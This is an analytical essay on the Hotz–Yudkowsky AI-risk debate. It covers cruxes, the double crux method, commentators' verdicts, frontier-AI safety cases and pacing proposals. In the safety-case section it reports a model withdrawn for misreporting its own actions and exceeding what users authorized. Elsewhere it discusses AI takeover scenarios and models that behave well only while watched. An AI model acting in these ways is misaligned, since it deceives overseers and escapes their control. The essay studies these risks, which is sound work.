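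Hotz had granted that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and he suspected that alignment had no solution. The gap was still in dispute, so his arguments about competition and people's own AIs threatened Yudkowsky's case much more than his argument about nanobots did. For those arguments to work, AIs have to keep competing, some have to stay loyal to people, and the loyal ones have to be strong enough to protect people. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, all three would hold about half the time. People might still survive if one failed, but Hotz would need another argument to show that.

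Another commenter under Mowshowitz's notes defended Hotz's method by describing a debate among three possibilities: AI might be safe, it might cause problems that people can contain, or it might kill nearly everyone. He thought the third required AI to have goals, keep those goals stable, improve itself rapidly and have the means to kill. Refuting any one of these requirements would therefore rule out the third possibility but not the second.

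The first commenter replied that neither rapid self-improvement nor stable goals were necessary. He argued that a machine with the means to kill everyone would be worrying even without goals, and that companies are trying to build the most capable systems they can. This is a good argument for worrying, but it doesn't establish that everyone will probably die. Nuclear weapons have no goals either, and people have lived with thousands of them for decades. The three-way division also shows that someone can reject Yudkowsky's conclusion without sharing Hotz's optimism about the alternative.

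### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky thought that people could know the outcome without knowing how it would come about. Stockfish will beat any human player, though nobody can name the moves it will use. Chess even has a formula for this. Under the Elo rating system, if one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't contain a single move.

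It works because chess players have played an enormous number of games, which show how good each player is and how much a given lead is worth. Nobody has records like these for wars between humanity and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky has to argue that the world is a contest in which greater intelligence usually wins, which isn't true of every contest. In noughts and crosses, for example, a competent child can draw every game against a superintelligence.

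War and technology leave far more room for skill than noughts and crosses, and people are still finding better weapons and strategies. But results also depend on resources, luck and how much each side is willing to lose. The United States had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and still didn't achieve its aims. People can also do things that Stockfish's opponent can't, such as switching off an AI before a conflict starts.

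Stockfish is also designed to win. Anyone who claims that an AI will defeat humanity must first show that it would have a goal that requires doing so. The chess example supports Yudkowsky's claim about what a large gap in ability would mean, but not his claim about what goals AIs would have.

Yudkowsky's comparison with perpetual motion raises the same difficulty. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* pointed out that people working on alignment do not find the dangers as obvious as Yudkowsky does, and wondered why someone so good at explaining things had not explained this better. If Yudkowsky cannot say how people will lose, he at least needs to name a principle, as well tested as the conservation of energy, that makes losing certain.

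### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against something as evidence for it. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* accuses Hotz of arguing this way in his reply about dates.

Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive is no reason to think it will arrive late. Hotz said politicians would ask about a range from one year to a thousand. If every year in that range is equally likely, the chance that it arrives within ten years is less than 1 per cent. But if it is equally likely to take 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, or 100 to 1,000 years, the chance is one in three. Someone who knew nothing about the date would have no reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

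The charge of arguing from ignorance is less fair to Hotz's whole case, because his post the next day gave reasons, though possibly poor ones, for a late date, including the number of doublings still to come.

Hotz made a similar mistake about what superintelligences could do. Mowshowitz noticed that Hotz often said a task would be hard for them because people find it hard. *Some thoughts* objects that people don't have superhuman knowledge of which problems are unsolvable. But Yudkowsky sometimes made the opposite mistake. He treated the lack of proof that superintelligences can't cooperate reliably as a reason to think they would be clever enough to do it.

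Yudkowsky's argument about what an AI would want could go wrong in the same way. Even if nobody knows how to set an AI's goals, the goals won't necessarily be bad. He also needs to show that goals that leave people alive and free are so rare that training is unlikely to produce them by accident.

### Safety cases

By late 2026, leading AI companies were publicly accepting the burden of showing that what they build is safe, a burden Hotz had not accepted. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power.

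*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 included an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

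OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

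That same day, news came out that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. OpenAI had acted on evidence of a problem. A safety case would have required OpenAI to explain why its tests would have revealed a dangerous model, even if they had found nothing. Mowshowitz wasn't sure that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be a huge improvement.

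Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would judge the case and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. If four reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a bad case, about 6 per cent of bad cases would get through. But the reviewers would work for the same company and read the same documents, so they might well miss the same flaws.

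OpenAI's leaders extended the principle to superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's leaders also warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. This warning is close to Yudkowsky's point about a sufficient gap.

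Amodei published his own proposals the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI and isn't fixed like a roll of the dice. He wants governments to be able to stop companies from training or using a model that poses an unacceptable risk or falls short of the safety standards for its abilities, according to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). When the evidence is unclear, a model goes ahead if the government has to show that the risk is unacceptable, but waits if the company has to show that the model meets the standard.

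Amodei still believes that AI can be built safely, and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). On that approach, Anthropic continues unless it comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or how Anthropic would find out if it wasn't. He also doubts that written risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them.

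Governments were asking for less than this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fitted California's law on AI transparency and the European Union's code of practice. Britain's AI Security Institute was helping companies develop best practice that might later become formal standards, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it said it was not seeking to impose requirements. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, so developers could not win permission to build it by proving it safe.

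Some people who favour slowing AI development think safety cases are the wrong way to do it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to approve models, and might officially approve a dangerous one. They might also find no strong evidence of danger even when the danger was high, and treating that lack of evidence as proof of safety would be another argument from ignorance.

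Westover also worries about stopping too late. He compares safety cases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. As a stopgap, he suggests rules such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Amodei proposes a similar wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. A waiting period would not require anyone to prove first that a particular model was dangerous or safe, though someone would still have to choose its length.

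## Whether the debate reached a crux, according to its commentators

Commentators disagreed about whether the debate reached a crux. According to Mowshowitz's notes, Hotz announced at 1:24 that he and Yudkowsky had reached the whole crux, which was whether superintelligences could cooperate, and he thought this was awesome. A viewer who posted a summary on LessWrong also called that question the crux. Mowshowitz, writing the same month, thought the conversation had already gone wrong by then and that Yudkowsky's case didn't need his claims about cooperation. They could all be partly right, because a question can be a crux for one person but not for another.

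### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a belief that another belief depends on, so a person who gave up the first would also give up the second. The idea of a double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning at workshops and has many ties to LessWrong. In *Double crux*, Sabien (2017) presented it to the forum's readers as a way for people who disagree to understand each other.

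CFAR's usual example of a double crux is school uniforms. Suppose a parent wants uniforms because they believe uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. If the parent would stop wanting uniforms on learning that they have no such effect, that belief is the parent's crux. Suppose also that a teacher opposes uniforms, thinks they do nothing about class, and would support them if they did. The effect on class is then a double crux, and the two can investigate it by comparing schools.

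CFAR also defines the term more formally. One person believes A and another believes not-A. A double crux is a statement B with these properties:

- The first person believes B, and would give up A if B turned out to be false.
- The second person believes not-B, and would accept A if B turned out to be true.

Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. The parent and the teacher have made progress even before they visit a school, since they now agree that uniforms are worth having if they ease class divisions and otherwise aren't. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts this agreement as success whether or not anyone changes their mind. He also warns that the method rests on informal theories and had not yet been formally studied.

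Cruxes are hard to find in a public contest. Anyone who says what would change their mind shows the opponent where to attack, and Sabien notes that a person who wants to win may bury the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points. CFAR describes double crux as the opposite of a public political debate. Hotz and Yudkowsky had not agreed to use double crux and were speaking to a live audience, so it would be surprising if they had followed it closely.

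### What the commentators thought

Miessler gave the harshest verdict on the conversation, writing on 24 August 2023 that debates like this one "fail to isolate the disagreements". He wanted debaters to find a disagreement, state their positions on it, listen to a rebuttal, and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on. He complained that in practice they produce "39 different versions" of the second step. He compared the result to an old martial arts film in which the fighters make many movements but never simply hit each other.

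Miessler thought Hotz lost because listeners had to work out what his argument was. Miessler eventually found two arguments, that people will have time to adapt to AI and that there is no reason to expect AIs to develop goals that conflict with ours. He considered Yudkowsky's answer about goals "rock solid". He answered the argument about time himself, pointing out that it took only a few years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and that people were now spending tens of billions of dollars on further progress.

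Miessler's reconstruction leaves out cooperation between AIs, although Hotz had called it the whole crux. This weakens Miessler's complaint, because Hotz and Yudkowsky did isolate at least one disagreement and both stated their positions on it. But they never resolved it, and the complaint is fair about most of the other topics.

Mowshowitz thought the conversation wandered among 10 to 20 metaphors and talking points, each worth hearing once. Yudkowsky would give a standard answer and Hotz would usually change the subject, even the few times when the answer wasn't fully convincing and Hotz could have gone deeper. Mowshowitz partly blamed Yudkowsky's stock of prepared replies, which a good conversation with him has to get past. Hotz had also prepared, mostly well, but for the standard points that Mowshowitz would have preferred to skip. Mowshowitz also thought the points Hotz treated as essential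 to Yudkowsky's case usually weren't.

*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written by a viewer, calls foom the missed opportunity, saying that the two men passed over it too quickly and that Yudkowsky was wrong to say they didn't disagree about it. Mowshowitz's notes suggest that Hotz said this, but either way they didn't explore the subject. *Some thoughts* also finds the argument over the prisoner's dilemma unimpressive, arguing that AIs that couldn't make unbreakable pacts might still negotiate better than people, and that AIs that betrayed one another wouldn't necessarily be friendly to humans.

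The viewer doubted that the debate had shifted Hotz's views much, and wanted software to map the arguments about AI risk so that people could find the important ones. The viewer liked one existing project, an interactive guide based on interviews with 97 AI researchers. Miessler similarly wanted a public collection of points and counterpoints on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Even commentators who looked for a crux found different ones. The LessWrong summary identified it as whether superintelligences could cooperate, because people might be able to play them off against each other if they couldn't make deals. A reader who knew the debate only from that summary thought both men's central arguments were weak and probably wrong. Commenting on Mowshowitz's notes, another reader said the real crux was whether an AI could know that a rival was running the code it had shown.

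Two LessWrong commenters argued at length about whether AIs could cooperate by sending simple programs to negotiate for them. When one asked how this related to the crux of the debate, the other replied that he was correcting a local mistake, which can be worth doing even if nothing larger depends on it. That is true, but the exchange also shows that a careful argument can go on for a long time without changing anyone's view of the main question.

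A few readers moved towards Hotz. One had expected AGI in one to three years and ended up closer to ten, "agreeing with Hotz by the end". The change came after the first hour, at a point that Mowshowitz hadn't written down. But it concerned only when AGI would arrive, and someone who thinks AGI is ten years away can still expect it to kill everyone.

Another reader agreed with Hotz "on the bigger picture" but wanted him to go into more detail on the individual points. This reader also thought it very unlikely that many superintelligences would compete, because machines with no sense of self would merge. Hotz's conclusion depends on that competition, so this reader, one of his few declared supporters, had rejected his main premise.

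Most of these verdicts come from a forum that Yudkowsky founded, so they are a poor guide to what Hotz's followers thought. They still include criticism of Yudkowsky, for arguing without much skill and for defending claims he didn't need. Miessler, who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, thought he had overlooked how hard it is to do anything well on the first try. Miessler imagined someone using an AI agent to hire a swarm of drones to bomb a political activist. He expected dozens of similar attacks within two days and an almost immediate response from lawmakers, which would leave an AI no chance to go from invisible to unstoppable in a single step. Hotz could have used this argument, because it gives a reason why a slower takeoff might save people.

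### The crux Hotz named

Of the two debaters, only Hotz seems to have published an account of where they disagreed. In his post of 16 August, he replaced the crux he had announced on stage with the question of whether AIs will look like formal systems or stay inscrutable. He was still "so glad" that he and Yudkowsky had found an empirical disagreement about the prisoner's dilemma.

The two answers are connected because inscrutability was one of Hotz's reasons for doubting that AIs could cooperate. CFAR recommends that people who have found a crux B look for a C beneath it, then a D, until they reach something they can research or test. Researchers can study whether AI systems are becoming easier to interpret, but they can't yet observe how two superintelligences would play the prisoner's dilemma.

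The disagreement about the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not quite empirical. To make it so, someone would have to find a test on existing systems that both men accepted in advance. A commenter under Mowshowitz's notes proposed a new tournament in which people would describe their strategies in English and a language model would determine each strategy's moves, since many people in earlier tournaments had failed to turn their ideas into working programs.

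A tournament like this probably wouldn't have changed Hotz's mind. He was 99 per cent sure of his answer, so he would have needed very strong evidence. He already accepted that some simple programs could cooperate, so more examples would have counted for very little.

Hotz may also have had reasons for optimism that he didn't give. One of Mowshowitz's readers shared a tweet claiming that Hotz had said on a stream before the debate that the real reason the "doomers" wouldn't win was that God is real. According to the tweet, he also said he wouldn't bring this up with Yudkowsky. Another reader couldn't tell whether Hotz or the person tweeting was serious. If Hotz was, refuting every argument he made on stage might not have changed his mind.

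### Applying the definition

To apply CFAR's definition, let A be the claim that AI will probably wipe out humanity, which Yudkowsky believed and Hotz did not. The table lists five points the two men disputed and shows whether either would have changed his mind about A if he had accepted the other's view on that point. "Stated" means the answer is based on something he said or wrote about the point. "Inferred" means it follows from the rest of his argument, and he might have disagreed.

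| Disputed point | Would it have moved Hotz? | Would it have moved Yudkowsky? |
|---|---|---|
| Foom | Probably, if one AI got far ahead (inferred) | No, he said it was not a crux (stated) |
| Cooperation between AIs | Yes, he called it the whole crux (stated) | Probably not (inferred) |
| The form AIs take | Probably, he suggested it as the crux (stated, tentatively) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Brain efficiency | Hardly (inferred) | Hardly (inferred) |
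| Arrival date | Not by itself (stated) | Only if it was very late (inferred) |

**Foom.** Yudkowsky's answer is the clearest in the table because he gave it several times. Hotz said an economy doubling every day would be scary, which suggests that speed mattered to him. But "scary" is weaker than "fatal", and his argument depends more on competition than on speed. Foom would probably have changed his mind only if it left one AI without serious rivals.

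Hotz and Yudkowsky might have made more progress on "foom" if they had attached numbers to it. Sabien retells how Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s, found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. Hotz and Yudkowsky likewise meant different things by "foom". CFAR advises people to write down the exact statement they are discussing and not to change it without saying so. Writing the statement on a whiteboard would at least have stopped Hotz from saying, for what Mowshowitz thought was the fifth time, that they both dismissed foom.

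Hotz had good reason to think that cooperation between superintelligences was Yudkowsky's crux too, since Yudkowsky had said that they would work together against people and defended the claim at length. But Yudkowsky's closing comparison with perpetual motion doesn't depend on that claim. Superintelligences could all be indifferent to people whether they kept a treaty with one another or fought forever. Nobody asked him directly whether he would still expect everyone to die if AIs could never trust one another. He might have said that people would then have slightly better odds, which is why the table says "probably".

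Hotz and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the form AIs would take, and the same discovery could have pushed them in opposite directions. If engineers learned to build superintelligence as a formal system, Hotz would have had more reason to worry, since the machines could prove things about one another and make deals. Yudkowsky might have worried less, since people could perhaps read such a machine and set its goals correctly. A LessWrong commenter described him as believing that AIs made of ordinary algorithms would be easier to align than neural networks. This question is therefore not a double crux, which requires both people to agree on which answer would support the disputed claim.

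The discovery would not have reassured Yudkowsky if AIs became formal systems only by rebuilding themselves, as he expected, because by then it would be too late for people to choose the AIs' goals. He would still have had his original reason to fear AIs if they stayed inscrutable forever, as Hotz hoped.

The two men exchanged figures about the brain's efficiency for about four minutes, but the answer would probably have changed neither man's conclusion. Hotz could still hope that many competing AIs would restrain one another even if the brain wastes a great deal of energy, and Yudkowsky could still expect a data centre to outthink people if the brain is as efficient as physics allows, because a data centre can use far more power. CFAR describes the discomfort of sitting through ten minutes of conclusive proof of a side point "that never even had the potential of changing your mind". It advises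 people in that position to say so and suggest a better target for the discussion.

Hotz said that doom would not follow if AIs surpassed people at everything within ten years. An earlier arrival date would have changed his view of when to shut the machines down, which is a different question from A. Miessler summarized Yudkowsky as saying that it made no difference whether superintelligence took 1, 10 or 25 years, because people were unlikely to be ready. A delay of several centuries might have mattered to Yudkowsky if he thought researchers could solve alignment in that time.

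By this reckoning, three of the five points were probably cruxes for Hotz but none was for Yudkowsky, so none was a double crux. This helps explain why the two kept repeating themselves without making progress. Hotz chose most of the topics and naturally chose ones that mattered to him, and Yudkowsky kept answering that his conclusion would stand anyway.

### Whether an owner could trust a superintelligence

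The two men touched on a better candidate for the crux but did not pursue it. This was whether anyone will be able to give a superintelligence the goals its owner wants. Yudkowsky believed that nobody would learn to do this in time. In his closing argument he imagined people saying "this is my super intelligence" when they couldn't shape its goals. According to the LessWrong summary, Hotz said that his computer had always been aligned with him.

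If Hotz was right, some of the most powerful minds would want what their owners wanted, and Yudkowsky could no longer say that none of them cared whether people survived. If Yudkowsky was right, people couldn't count on their own AIs to defend them, as Hotz's picture of armed, independent citizens required. Hotz could still hope that the machines would be too busy fighting one another or mining Jupiter to threaten people, but he had admitted that they might come back. This is an inference from both men's arguments. Neither called the question a crux, though it comes closer to the definition than anything in the table.

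The question is also easier to study than how superintelligences would behave towards one another. Engineers can already test whether AI systems follow their owners' instructions, and whether this gets harder as the systems become more capable. Yudkowsky would object that a system might behave well only until it no longer had to, so he and Hotz would have had to agree first on what result would count, which is a normal part of the method.

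Hotz and Yudkowsky came closest to discussing the crux at 1:22. Hotz claimed that AIs could cooperate only if alignment had a solution, and asked whether people would be fine if it had none. This was the kind of if-then question that CFAR wants people to ask. Yudkowsky answered that such a universe would be very strange and that we don't live in it. He would have helped Hotz more by explaining what he thought would happen there. Mowshowitz thought that everyone in that universe would die, and that this was too obvious to need explaining.

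The question also raises a difficulty for Hotz's position, which requires that people can align their AIs even though the AIs can't solve alignment themselves. If nobody can align a superintelligence, the machines may be unable to trust one another, as he hoped, but people can't trust their own machines either.

Hotz could answer this by distinguishing tools from minds. An owner might be able to control the memoryless, isolated AIs that the LessWrong summary proposes without having solved alignment in general. Hotz would then have had to show that such tools could hold off superintelligences without those restrictions, and Yudkowsky would have had a precise claim to attack. Instead, the debate returned to the prisoner's dilemma two minutes later.

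In conversations between three people, CFAR asks the least active one to listen for places where the other two are talking past each other and offer a translation. Patel came close to doing this at 1:27, when he asked why any of this would save people even if Hotz was right. This was the right question for finding out whether the two men shared a crux, but they began their closing statements two minutes later.
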